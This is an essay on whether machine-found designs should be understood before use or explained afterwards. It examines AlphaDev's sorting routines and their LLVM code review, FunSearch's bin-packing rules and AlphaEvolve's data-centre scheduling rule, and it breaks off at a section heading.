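# Machine-made designs: requiring that they be understandable before use, or explaining them afterwards

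## What it means to understand a machine-made design, and when understanding can be demanded

Computers now find many kinds of design that people once had to work out themselves, including sorting routines, circuits, game strategies and mathematical proofs. These machine-made designs come from automated search or learning, and they often pass their tests before anyone can say why they work. People who want to use one can require that someone understand it first (an advance requirement), or they can use it now and work out why it works afterwards (retrospective explanation).

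The maintainer of a widely used software library might receive a sorting routine that a machine found. It runs faster than the present routine and passes every test, and the maintainer has to answer today. If the maintainer refuses, millions of programs will keep running the slower code until someone has studied the new routine, but accepting it means using code whose limits nobody on the project knows. Something similar happened in early 2022, when DeepMind offered the LLVM project's C++ library sorting routines from its system AlphaDev. Klauser (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, approved the sorting logic after checking it.

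### The design and the system that found it

AlphaDev uses a neural network to guide a search through sequences of processor instructions. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained that network for a million iterations, and its weights are as hard to read as those of any large network. But only the programs found by the search went into the library. The one for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and a patient programmer can read them all.

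So an opaque search system can produce a readable artefact, and the reverse also happens. Researchers settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring the whole numbers, with search software whose methods are well understood, but the proof takes up 200 terabytes and nobody will ever read it through (Williamson, 2026, *AI and humanity's long conversation*). Anyone who objects to "black boxes" therefore has to specify whether they mean the search system or the artefact. The two are easy to separate for programs, circuits and proofs, but less so for games, where the network that learned a strategy is usually also the one that plays it.

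### Four things one can know about a design

With the 17-instruction program as the example, a person might know:

- what it does: it puts three numbers in ascending order;
- that it is correct: the output is right for every order in which three numbers can arrive, and there are few enough orders to try them all;
- why it works: an earlier step has already put two of the numbers in order, so a later step can find the smallest of the three by comparing only two;
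- when it fails: that later step gives wrong answers if it runs without the earlier one.

A precondition is something that must already be true of the input for a design to work correctly. A programmer who writes under the name Justine (2023) came upon one by accident, as described in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*. Justine gave the assembly code that DeepMind had published the numbers 3, 1, 2 and got back 2, 1, 3. The code was only a building block for a sorting routine, with a precondition of its own, and it lacked a swap that the complete routine performs. Someone who knew only that the code "sorts three numbers" and "has passed its tests" would have had no warning that it could return the wrong order.

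A person can have one of the four kinds of knowledge without the others. The clearest example of knowing that a result is correct without knowing why is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. Alpöge made it with the AI model Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what the Lean community checked: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core. The proof passed these checks, but they don't show why the hypothesis is true. A week later, Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of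 the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that mathematicians could not yet follow the argument.

Bin packing shows more ways in which knowledge can be partial. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch found rules that used fewer bins than best fit. FunSearch uses a language model to propose short programs, and an automatic score determines which to keep. Its developers said such programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tried to interpret the rules in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*.

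One rule, c12, is a list of if-then conditions that any programmer can read. Herrmann and Pallez simplified it to putting each item where it leaves less than about 7 units of space or, if no bin allows that, in the first bin where it leaves more than 21. On the test problems, with bins of 150 units, it beat best fit by 2.0% on average. They trace the gain to two features of those problems. No item was smaller than 20 units, so a bin with less space than that could take no more items, and it helped to avoid closing bins with a lot of room left. There were also many items, so the bins that stayed open eventually filled up. With fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse than best fit.

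Knowing why FunSearch's rules succeed also shows when they fail, which is the main practical argument for wanting an explanation. Benchmarking can also reveal failures. Other researchers had already used it to find that the rules did badly on items with other size distributions, before Herrmann and Pallez explained why. But benchmarking finds only the failures that somebody thinks to test for.

The other rule, c14, also fits in a few readable lines, one of which subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin next to it. Herrmann and Pallez could learn no more from reading the code, so they compared c14's choices, item by item, with those of a simpler rule. They found that c14 tends to open a new bin when the item would leave less than about 20 units of space in the best available bin. That threshold appears nowhere in the code. They had to infer it from the rule's choices, as they would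 have for a program they couldn't read.

### Legibility, explanation and verification

A design is legible if a competent person can follow it well enough to spot errors and say when it will fail. Just being able to read it is clearly too weak a standard. Although c12 and c14 are both ordinary Python, c12 is legible with some effort and c14 is not.

The part about spotting errors comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of language models that solve school mathematics problems. The paper sets two conditions for a "prover", which writes solutions, and a "verifier", which accepts or rejects them. Completeness requires that for every problem the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind, including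 a deceptive one. In practice, the researchers settle for approximations of both. A maintainer who approved every patch would meet the verifier's half of completeness, but the approvals would be no evidence that the patches were correct. Legibility also depends on the reader, since a chip designer may understand a circuit that a programmer cannot.

Kirchner and colleagues separate legibility from explainability. An explanation describes how the model reasoned, whether or not it reasoned well, while a legible solution lets a reader check the answer without knowing how the model reached it. Either can exist without the other, and they add that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding. The same distinction applies to designs. A full account of how AlphaDev's network picks instructions would explain the search system but would not show whether a particular routine sorts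 correctly. Some policy documents use "legibility" for the decision-making process rather than the answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the capacity to represent an AI agent's decision-making process in accessible terms.

An explanation of a design, as opposed to the system that produced it, is an account of why the design works. It is faithful if it describes how the design actually works, rather than only making a plausible case for the result. Faithfulness comes in degrees and can sometimes be measured. Herrmann and Pallez wrote their summary of c12 as a separate program, which used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of test problems and never differed by more than one bin. They acknowledge that their looser summary of c14 differs noticeably from what c14 does.

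Verifying a design means establishing, by proof or exhaustive check, that it meets its specification, whether or not anyone understands it. Ordinary testing is weaker. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers can be checked exhaustively, but Mankowitz and colleagues judged the correctness of another AlphaDev routine, which unpacks compressed integers, on 80 inputs that covered common uses. Even a perfect verification reveals little beyond whether the design meets its specification. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), an essay hostile to automated proving, argues that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys only a single bit of information, verified or not verified.

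That understates the bit's value, which can be great, as it is for the Riemann hypothesis. The more serious weakness is that the specification may be wrong. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) points out that a proof assistant will certify a flawless proof of a theorem subtly different from the intended one. Someone has to notice the difference. Justine's experience was a small example of this, and the version of the building block in the library carries the same risk. One could prove that it sorts any three numbers whose last two are already in order, but a user who overlooked that condition and gave it 1, 3, 2 would get 1, 3, 2 back.

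Verifying a design also does not show that the explanation supplied with it is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that when a machine-checked proof comes with an argument in ordinary language, the argument can be wrong even though the proof is right, unless somebody confirms that each step of one matches the other. Mathematicians who learned from the argument would then misunderstand why the theorem is true.

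### When a demand for understanding has force

Requiring that a design be understood before use only works if someone can still refuse it. The library maintainer can refuse a patch they don't understand, because the patch has no effect until it is merged and the old routine keeps working in the meantime. A journal can decline to publish a machine-checked proof until mathematicians understand it, but the theorem's truth doesn't depend on their understanding.

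Anyone who can reject a design until it is understood also needs a way to tell when it has been understood, which is hard. Williamson observes that mathematicians, unable to measure understanding directly, have for centuries used proof as a proxy. This worked well while the people who wrote proofs generally understood them, but proof stops being a good measure once machines can produce it without understanding. If a rule required only a signed statement that "the reviewer understands this code", that statement would also stop being a good measure, probably sooner.

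One better test, which Herrmann and Pallez adopt from earlier research, counts a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They conclude that nobody looking at the code of c14 alone could have predicted that it would beat best fit. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was valid. A maintainer could run a similar test by mixing altered copies of a routine with sound ones and checking whether reviewers catch them. Such tests measure whether people can find faults and predict behaviour, which is most of what a library needs, though a mathematician would want more.

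Some designs are beyond any reader's understanding, and search systems tend to produce them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains why this happens with proofs. Training rewards a proof if the proof checker accepts it, whether or not people can read it. The essay predicts proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime. Algorithms present a similar problem. According to *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), systems that design algorithms automatically seldom show why a result performs well or which of its parts are responsible. Getting designs that people can understand requires either limiting the search or doing more work after it, and both have drawbacks.

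### What the demand costs

The legibility tax is whatever one loses by insisting on legible designs. Kirchner and colleagues use the term for the drop in accuracy they saw when they trained a model to write checkable solutions, and credit the idea to Jan Leike. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Leike divides the taxes on making an AI system behave as intended into lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and the delay before release. For machine-made designs, the equivalents are a worse design, the work of explaining it, and a delay in getting it.

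Development time and model performance can change independently. Leike recalls that OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a usable assistant, and that the same steps later took three months because the team could reuse data and code. The faster work did not require a weaker model.

Requiring that a design be understood before use can delay its adoption or lead people to choose a less efficient substitute, and it matters a good deal which loss is larger. Suppose a new routine would save 100 processor-hours a day. If a maintainer holds it back for 30 days while someone studies it, the delay loses 3,000 hours of savings. If the maintainer instead immediately adopts an understandable substitute that saves only 90 hours a day, that choice loses 10 hours every day the substitute stays in use, and the total loss exceeds 3,000 hours after 300 days.

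In the bin-packing case, the rules people could understand performed better than the machine-made ones. Once Herrmann and Pallez understood the principle behind FunSearch's rules, they wrote simple rules with two adjustable thresholds. With the best thresholds for each type of problem, these beat c12 by 0.71% and c14 by 0.12% on average, and the tuning took minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them find it, so the simple rules might never have been written without the machine search. This isn't an argument against requiring understanding before use, because people could still find and study a design they weren't yet allowed to use. In this case, meeting that requirement would have taken labour and time.

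Williamson's own experience is a favourable example of how long understanding can take. He and several collaborators were looking for large hypercubes, the many-dimensional relatives of the cube, inside the network that links permutations differing by a single swap. Overnight, AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system that searches for programs, found a program that did far better than anything they had. They did not understand why, and needed several days to turn the program into mathematics. They had scored it only on permutations of 10 to 50 objects, but the explanation gave them a construction for every size, within a constant factor of the best possible.

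Several days is a short wait for that. The legibility tax may be mainly a delay, and some sceptics of understanding seem to agree, though not about its length. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress". Choosing between the two approaches requires first settling whether delay is the main drawback, which depends on how often a legible design of equal quality exists and whether people can find it. If none exists, or if the explanation never comes, an advance requirement means the design can never be used.

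Explaining designs afterwards also has a weakness, and the hypercube work hints that people may not keep up with the machine. It took the machine one night to produce a single program and the mathematicians several days to explain it. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Zittrain (2022) gives that name to relying on answers that people have put off explaining. Such reliance is harmless only if someone eventually explains the answers. We therefore also need to settle when later explanation stops catching up, either because designs arrive faster than people can study them or because some have no explanation that a person could hold in mind.

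## AlphaDev's sorting routines: what was understood before release and what came later

AlphaDev's sorting routines are a popular example of explaining a machine-made design after it is in use. In the usual account, a machine found code that nobody understood, a library with millions of users adopted it, and people later figured out why it worked. DeepMind encouraged this reading in its announcement, which, as Justine notes, compared the discovery to move 37, a move by its Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake.

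The public record of the code review shows that before the library accepted AlphaDev's routines, DeepMind's engineers had turned them into readable C++ and the reviewers had worked out when the new code would run slower than the old. Later work mostly explained the routines to a wider audience and corrected claims about them.

### How AlphaDev found the routines

Mankowitz and colleagues had AlphaDev play a single-player game in which each move adds one processor instruction to the end of a program. An instruction might compare the numbers in two registers, which are among the processor's few internal slots, or copy a number into one. After every move, AlphaDev runs the unfinished program on test inputs, and its neural network uses the resulting contents of registers and memory to suggest the next move. The reward depends on whether the program's outputs are correct and how fast it runs.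 For routines that sort a fixed quantity of numbers, the researchers used the program's length as a stand-in for speed. Where length was a poor guide, they timed the program on real machines. The test inputs for three numbers covered every possible order, so a winning program was certain to sort them correctly.

The researchers compared the results with sorting networks, the best existing human designs. A sorting network is a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps, each of which puts the numbers in two given positions in order. On the x86 processors that AlphaDev wrote for, each step takes four instructions: one copies a number to a spare register, one compares the two numbers, and two are conditional moves, which copy a number only if the comparison came out a certain way. These programs have no branches, which are points where a processor has to predict the next instruction and loses time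 if the prediction is wrong.

The best network for three numbers has three steps, which take 12 instructions. Loading the numbers from memory and storing them takes six more, for a total of 18. AlphaDev found a program with 17. For four numbers it matched the 28 instructions of the five-step network, and for five numbers it needed 42, compared with 46 for the nine-step network. A variant of the system saved three instructions on six numbers, two on seven and one on eight. AlphaDev also wrote routines for lists of varying length, up to three, four or five numbers, which took 4% to 6% less time than the human versions. Only the routines for exactly three, four and five numbers were added to the library.

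### The swap move

The saving on three numbers comes from what Mankowitz and colleagues call the AlphaDev swap move. In the C++ library it became a function named `__partially_sorted_swap`, which takes three numbers x, y and z. Without the C++ details, it has six lines:

```
r = z < x
t = r ? z : x     (the smaller of x and z)
z = r ? x : z     (the larger of x and z)
r = t < y
x = r ? x : y
y = r ? y : t
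```

The notation `r ? z : x` means z if r is true, and x otherwise. The function requires y and z to be in order already, so the complete routine for three numbers first runs an ordinary compare-and-swap on the last two positions.

The input 3, 1, 2 meets the precondition because 1 comes before 2. Since z is smaller than x, t becomes 2 and z becomes 3. Then t is not smaller than y, so x becomes 1 and y becomes 2, giving 1, 2, 3.

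In the input 2, 3, 1, the last two numbers are out of order. Again z is smaller than x, so t becomes 1 and z becomes 2. This time t is smaller than y, so x and y keep their values of 2 and 3. The result is 2, 3, 2, which is in the wrong order and no longer contains the 1.

The loss happens because the function skips a copy. Two ordinary compare-and-swap steps would put t, the smaller of x and z, into x before comparing it with y, which takes an extra instruction. AlphaDev's version leaves the old value in x, which is harmless as long as the precondition holds. If z was smaller than x, then t equals z, and y is no larger than z, so the fifth line overwrites x with y anyway. Otherwise, t equals x and the copy would change nothing.

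Mankowitz and colleagues make the same argument using minimums. If the inputs are A, B and C, the first output should be min(A, B, C). Since B is already no larger than C, min(A, B) gives the same answer.

The table covers all six possible orders of three distinct input numbers. Its last column shows the output of the earlier human-written function, which does a compare-and-swap on x and z and then one on x and y.

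| Input | Precondition met? | AlphaDev's building block | Two ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | yes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | yes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | no | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | no | 2, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | no | 3, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Misusing the older design may put the numbers in the wrong order, but it can't lose any of them, because a compare-and-swap only moves numbers around. The new design can destroy data if its precondition isn't met. Testing the complete routine would never reveal this, because that routine always meets the precondition, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the building block elsewhere.

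The last row also shows that the published explanation doesn't hold for every input. Mankowitz and colleagues summarise the three outputs as min(A, B), max(min(A, C), B) and max(A, C). For the input 3, 2, 1, these formulas give 2, 2, 3, but the C++ function returns 3, 2, 3. The formulas match the code for every input that meets the function's precondition, but for only some of the inputs that don't.

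Justine's test returned 2, 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 2 because it ran a translation of the published assembly code, which works only when the last two input numbers are in descending order. The C++ function sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly and fails on some other inputs, so the test doesn't contradict the table.

AlphaDev's other trick, the copy move, works on a similar principle. In the network for eight numbers, it applies to a group of steps that takes four inputs, A, B, C and D. One output is the larger of B and min(A, C, D). Earlier steps guarantee that D is at least as large as min(A, C), so the program can leave D out of the minimum and save an instruction. The library has no special routine for eight numbers and doesn't use the copy move.

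The swap move accounts for the whole saving in the library's routine for five numbers. The routine uses the building block three times and saves one instruction each time, which reduces the total from 46 to 43. AlphaDev had found a 42-instruction program, but Mankowitz and colleagues chose a 43-instruction one because it led to faster C++. A reader can confirm that the precondition holds each time. The routine first sorts the fourth and fifth numbers, then applies the building block to the third, fourth and fifth. The next step changes only the second and fifth, so the third and fourth are still in order when the building block runs on the first, third and fourth. That leaves the third and fourth in order for its last use, on the second, third and fourth.

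The library's routine for four numbers has nothing new to explain. It consists of five ordinary compare-and-swap steps.

### What the reviewers worked out before April 2022

Marco Gelmi, a DeepMind engineer and co-author of the later paper, proposed the change on 24 January 2022. Gelmi wrote that the functions came from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and reported that they sorted random integers faster on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. Two days later Klauser remarked that the results for lists of four were generally poor, asked whether they could be improved, and admitted not having looked closely at the logic yet.

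Gelmi explained on 1 February that the results for four numbers in random order were very good. The poor results came from tests that repeatedly sorted the same arrangement, where the processor can predict every branch correctly. The older code then loses no time to wrong predictions, so the branch-free code has no advantage. Gelmi suspected that such data were unrealistic, but the explanation meant that the speed-up depends on the input order being hard to predict.

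Klauser also asked whether the new code could handle more than integers. Gelmi's team extended it to floating-point numbers, where it gave similar gains, then tried it on `optional<int>`, an integer that may be missing. There the new code was about as fast as the old on an Intel processor, but about 14% slower on ARM for lists of four or five. According to Gelmi, when the same C++ was used for this type, the compiler, which translates C++ into processor instructions, did not produce the conditional moves that had made the code fast.

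The most important question was how the new code would perform with comparators, functions that C++ programmers can supply to decide which of two items comes first. The new code avoids branches by always making the same comparisons, so it can't stop early when the items turn out to be in order. For three distinct items in random order, the older routine makes 2⅔ comparisons on average and the new one always makes three. For five items, the figures are about 7.7 and nine. The extra comparisons add almost no time when the items are integers, but they add a good deal when each one has to fetch and compare two customer records.

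One reviewer set out four cases to test this. In one, a program sorts integers that give the positions of records in a table, and the comparator compares the records. Gelmi agreed that the new code would slow this case down, but replied that the team had limited the patch to exclude it. The patch still included it, because its condition checked only the items' type and how they were stored in memory, and these items were ordinary integers. The engineers understood why the design could be slow, but the condition they wrote for using it didn't reflect that.

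Louis Dionne, another reviewer, pointed out the gap on 23 March. Dionne was still trying to understand "all the implications of this change" and asked, in deliberately naive terms, whether the new code, which saves time by avoiding branches but makes extra comparisons, would be slower than the old code when the comparator was slow. Ideally, Dionne added, the library would use the new code only where comparisons were fast, but detecting this is difficult or impossible. Dionne suggested allowing only trivial comparators such as "less than", but worried that this might exclude too many cases. On 31 March Gelmi confirmed that Dionne had understood correctly and adopted the suggestion.

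Dionne had also found the library's existing sorting tests rather thin. They checked only that the output was in order, so a routine that turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 would have passed. Gelmi added tests for other containers and item types, as well as a check that the output contains the same items as the input. That check was sensible because the design's building block can lose a number.

Klauser merged the patch on 8 April 2022, 74 days after Gelmi proposed it. *Nature* received the paper that July and published it on 7 June 2023, 14 months after the merge.

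LLVM had no formal rule that someone must understand a machine-made design before the library uses it, but ordinary code review served much the same purpose. By the time of the merge, people knew what the routines did, that they were correct, and the main conditions under which they would be slow. They very probably also knew why the swap move was safe. Mankowitz and colleagues describe reverse engineering AlphaDev's assembly code into C++, and a reviewer used the name `__partially_sorted_swap` in the discussion before the merge. That name only makes sense if whoever chose it knew the precondition. A comment above the function, which Justine quoted in June 2023, states the precondition.

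Understanding the code before release mainly caused a short delay. The delay was at most 74 days, because part of that time went on routine work such as making the code compile under the 2003 version of C++. Restricting the new code to simple comparators was a smaller but lasting drawback, because programs with a fast custom comparator have to use the older code even though the new code might be faster for them. In return, the restriction spared users with slow comparators a slowdown that benchmarks on random integers would not have revealed.

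AlphaDev's routines were unusually easy to understand, however, because they are a few lines long and closely resemble networks that specialists already knew. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a simpler, random search. When they started it from a nearly optimal program instead of from nothing, it found routines as short as AlphaDev's for sorting three, four and five numbers, and it used less computing. If a design differs from a familiar one in a few places, people only have to explain those differences. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long people would need to understand a design that resembles nothing they know.

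### What later work explained and what it corrected

The *Nature* paper made the reasoning behind the swap move public. In it, Mankowitz and colleagues reported performance improvements of up to 70% on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000, where the small routines do only part of the sorting. They attributed the improvements to both the swap move and the absence of branches. The routine for four numbers is an ordinary sorting network, so any gain from it must come from removing branches, which people already knew how to do.

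For long lists, a design by people made a bigger difference. Between the merge and the paper, Vaish (2022, *std::sort*) used a published algorithm, BlockQuickSort, to change how the same library function divides up long lists, and measured speed-ups of up to 50% when sorting numbers. The gap between that and the 1.7% is wide, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because only the 50% is a best case.

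Justine's account appeared five days after the paper and is the clearest explanation of the design for programmers. It lists the 18-instruction routine and marks the one copying instruction that AlphaDev's version omits. The routine gives correct results with or without that line, and Justine was not surprised that people had overlooked this for decades. Justine also rewrote the library's C++ as plain C so readers could follow the routines without knowing the library's conventions.

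The same article explains the design correctly but is wrong about how AlphaDev found it. AlphaDev builds each program from scratch, one instruction at a time, with a trained network suggesting the next. Justine instead describes it as deleting instructions at random to see whether the program breaks.

Justine also tested whether the small routines helped in practice. A sorting function that used them processed 255 megabytes per second on Justine's computer. When the function instead used insertion sort, a simple textbook method, for every list of up to 32 numbers, it processed 275. The result shows that a faster component can make the program around it slower, but it comes from one program on one machine. It doesn't refute the gains measured in the C++ library, where the older routines were different.

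Mankowitz and colleagues had written that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers, and that they had proved this by enumerating about 10³² programs over more than three days. Neri (2023) corrected both claims in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* and published a program with 14 instructions. Because that program uses a loop, which is an obvious way to shorten a program, Neri added a second with 15 instructions and no branches. The second program packs the results of three comparisons into a single number and uses it to find, in a small table, where each input belongs.

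Neri's other correction concerned speed. A straightforward C++ function made of three compare-and-swap steps compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program, but in tests on two processors with two compilers, AlphaDev's program took between 7% and 29% longer than the simple function. Neri does not claim to have invented the function, since somebody had very likely written it before. If those timings held everywhere, the version that anyone can read would also be the fastest way to sort three numbers.

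These results don't hold everywhere. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) compared the programs again and found that AlphaDev's took 6.7 milliseconds on a set of three-number lists, against 7.1 for the best of Neri's. Inside mergesort, a method for sorting long lists, Neri's best entry was faster, taking 1,220 milliseconds against AlphaDev's 1,297. A plain handwritten version with ordinary swaps was slightly faster than AlphaDev's on the short lists and slightly slower inside mergesort. Differences this small depend on the compiler, the processor and the surrounding program, so they don't show that either the machine's design or the human one is faster in general.

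Ullrich and Hack also searched all the programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves, and confirmed that none can sort three numbers in fewer instructions than AlphaDev's. Neri's programs are shorter because they use a loop or other kinds of instruction. The original claim was therefore true of programs limited to those three kinds of instruction, but its authors did not state that condition where they made the claim. The limit probably also helped keep AlphaDev's program readable, since it ruled out devices like Neri's lookup table, which is shorter but harder to follow.

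Ullrich and Hack found all 5,602 of the shortest programs for sorting three numbers. Many differ only in the order of their instructions or the names of their registers, and together they use only 23 different combinations of instructions. Although the programs are equally long, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's program ranked 1,494th of the more than 5,600 programs timed, which included some handwritten ones.

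Mankowitz and colleagues had considered an exhaustive search for programs that sort four numbers infeasible. Ullrich and Hack completed one in two weeks and found that no program shorter than the standard network exists, at least with those instructions. AlphaDev's tie with the human design was therefore the best result it could have achieved, but nobody could tell before this search whether a shorter program existed.

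They also found that choosing a different kind of instruction improves speed more than removing one instruction. Many processors can compute the smaller or larger of two numbers directly, which cuts a compare-and-swap from four instructions to three. A textbook sorting network written this way sorted three numbers in 5.29 milliseconds, faster than any of the 5,602 shortest programs.

Designs like AlphaDev's can also be found without a neural network. Ullrich and Hack used a conventional search guided by hand-written rules. On an ordinary computer, it found a program for sorting three numbers in about a tenth of a second and one for sorting five in 11 minutes. They put AlphaDev's times at six minutes and about 17 hours, on specialised hardware. AlphaDev had already shown that shorter programs existed, which may have made the search seem worth attempting. Even so, people who object to an opaque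 search system could now get equivalent sorting routines without one.

The paper and Justine's article explained why the design works, while Neri corrected claims about its length and speed. Ullrich and Hack supplied the condition missing from the claim about length and explained the tie on four numbers. None of them reported an input that the library's routines sort wrongly.

### The code in 2026

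The sorting code in LLVM's repository still used the swap move in August 2026. It contained `__partially_sorted_swap`, with the comment giving its precondition, and used it once in the routine for three numbers and three times in the routine for five. The code also kept the restriction that came out of Dionne's question, using these routines only for numbers stored side by side in memory and only when the comparator amounts to "less than" or "greater than".

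Developers have continued to edit the code around AlphaDev's routines. Klauser (2024), in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, merged the machine-made and older routines under common names. LLVM's developers first withdrew this change because it seemed to slow sorting of small inputs, then reinstated it because it fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones.

The 2024 change also gave the building block a return value, which the routine for three numbers stores as `__swapped2`. It should be true if the function moved anything and false otherwise. In the code, it is true unless z is smaller than x and t is smaller than y. Both can happen only if z is smaller than y, which the precondition rules out, so the function returns true for every permitted input. Given 1, 2, 3, it moves nothing and still returns true, whereas the older branching routine returns false. Tests of the sorted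 output can't detect the error because the numbers still come out in the right order, but a reader who knows the precondition can.

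## Restricting the search to designs people can read

AlphaDev's routines were easy to read partly by luck, because the few kinds of instruction it could use ruled out more obscure tricks. Developers can also make designs readable on purpose by limiting the search to a form that people can read, such as a short program, a formula or a small list of rules. They then reject any result that reviewers can't follow. Google has run its data centres with a design from such a search.

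### A seven-line rule for Google's data centres

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, has to pick a machine for each new job. A bad choice can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory, so no other job can use it. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) treated the task as bin packing in which each item has two sizes instead of one, since every job needs both processing capacity and memory.

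AlphaEvolve, the system that Williamson used on hypercubes, started from the rule that Borg already had and rewrote it. The rule scores each machine that could take the job, and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. If c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, the new rule is:

```
score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)
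```

The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal, and to more as the shares move apart. They count against a machine on which the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, three machines might score as follows:

| Free processors | Free memory (GB) | c | m | Score |
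|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The last machine scores worst because the job would leave it with 72 gigabytes of memory and only two processors to use them.

Anyone who reads the formula can also see that it divides by zero unless a job needs some of each resource. It is harder to see why the rule suits Google. It chooses the emptier of two equally balanced machines, whereas best fit would choose the fuller one. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads, and their evidence for that comes from testing. They scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, tried the winner on recent data that the search had not used, and then introduced it everywhere. On average it recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The rule had been in use for more than a year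 when Google DeepMind (2025) announced the result in May 2025.

Borg first lists the machines that can run a job, and the rule only ranks them. A flaw in the rule could therefore waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. This made it much less risky to use a rule that people only partly understood.

The alternative was a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning to choose the machines. Novikov and colleagues preferred the code because it performed better and was also easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If so, choosing a readable design involved no loss of performance. But they give no figures for the comparison, and the network may have lost because it was badly tuned. The case is good evidence that a readable rule can run a very large system, though an opaque rule might still have saved more.

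### Where the tax comes from

The best design of any kind performs at least as well as the best one in the chosen form, which performs at least as well as the best one reviewers accept. The performance lost by requiring readable designs is the difference between the first and the last. A narrow form or a strict reviewer can increase this loss.

In practice nobody knows the best design of any kind, so people compare the best designs their searches find in the time available. A narrower search can find a better design because it wastes less effort. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, found this with FunSearch, which produced the bin-packing rules c12 and c14. They supplied a fixed program and let the language model write only the function that sets priorities. This excluded many possible programs but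 improved the results, because the model no longer had to reproduce the parts that people already knew how to write.

FunSearch also favours short programs, while giving up little performance. It groups programs that earned identical scores on every test input. Within each group, it more often picks the shorter ones as examples for the language model to improve on, so length only matters between programs with the same scores. AlphaEvolve's users can also have a separate language model grade each program for simplicity. AlphaEvolve can then add the grade to the program's score, which may mean giving up some performance, or discard programs whose grades are too low. But a language model's grade doesn't show that a person could follow the final program, so someone still has to read it.

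Researchers learned how to build a large cap set by reading a program that FunSearch had found. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line (lines can wrap around the edges of the grid). In eight dimensions, the program builds a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs produced one of that size. The researchers noticed that the program checked whether the same number appeared at matching positions from the start and the end of a point's coordinates, and they used this to build the set by hand.

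They gained more from a related problem, which asks how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. In n dimensions it has roughly Cⁿ points, and earlier work had shown that C is at least 2.2180. One FunSearch program raised this bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and saw that it treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and they confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the resulting set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with that kind of symmetry. This left far fewer candidates, so FunSearch could work in higher dimensions. The bound rose to 2.2202, with most of the total improvement coming after the researchers had found the symmetry in the first program.

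A search for short programs suits symmetrical objects, because they have short descriptions. Novikov and colleagues suspect that for less symmetrical objects, which may not have short descriptions, AlphaEvolve does better by writing a program that searches for the object than one that constructs it directly. They credit this approach with results such as an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Each program had a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far, and the final result often came from several different programs run in turn.

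*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) also relies mainly on programs that search for a solution. A mathematician could follow every line of such a program without learning why 593 spheres fit, because its output is a list of coordinates. Accepting only programs that construct the arrangement directly would make the answer easier to understand but, if Novikov and colleagues are right, would often yield worse arrangements.

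Some improvements also lie outside the code that programmers normally write. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit the output of a compiler, which developers may inspect when debugging but don't normally change by hand. The edits made a core calculation in a large language model 32% faster. The team compared every proposed change with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. A rule that allowed only ordinary source code would have prevented that gain, unless someone could achieve the same improvement there.

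### One program for a whole family of experiments

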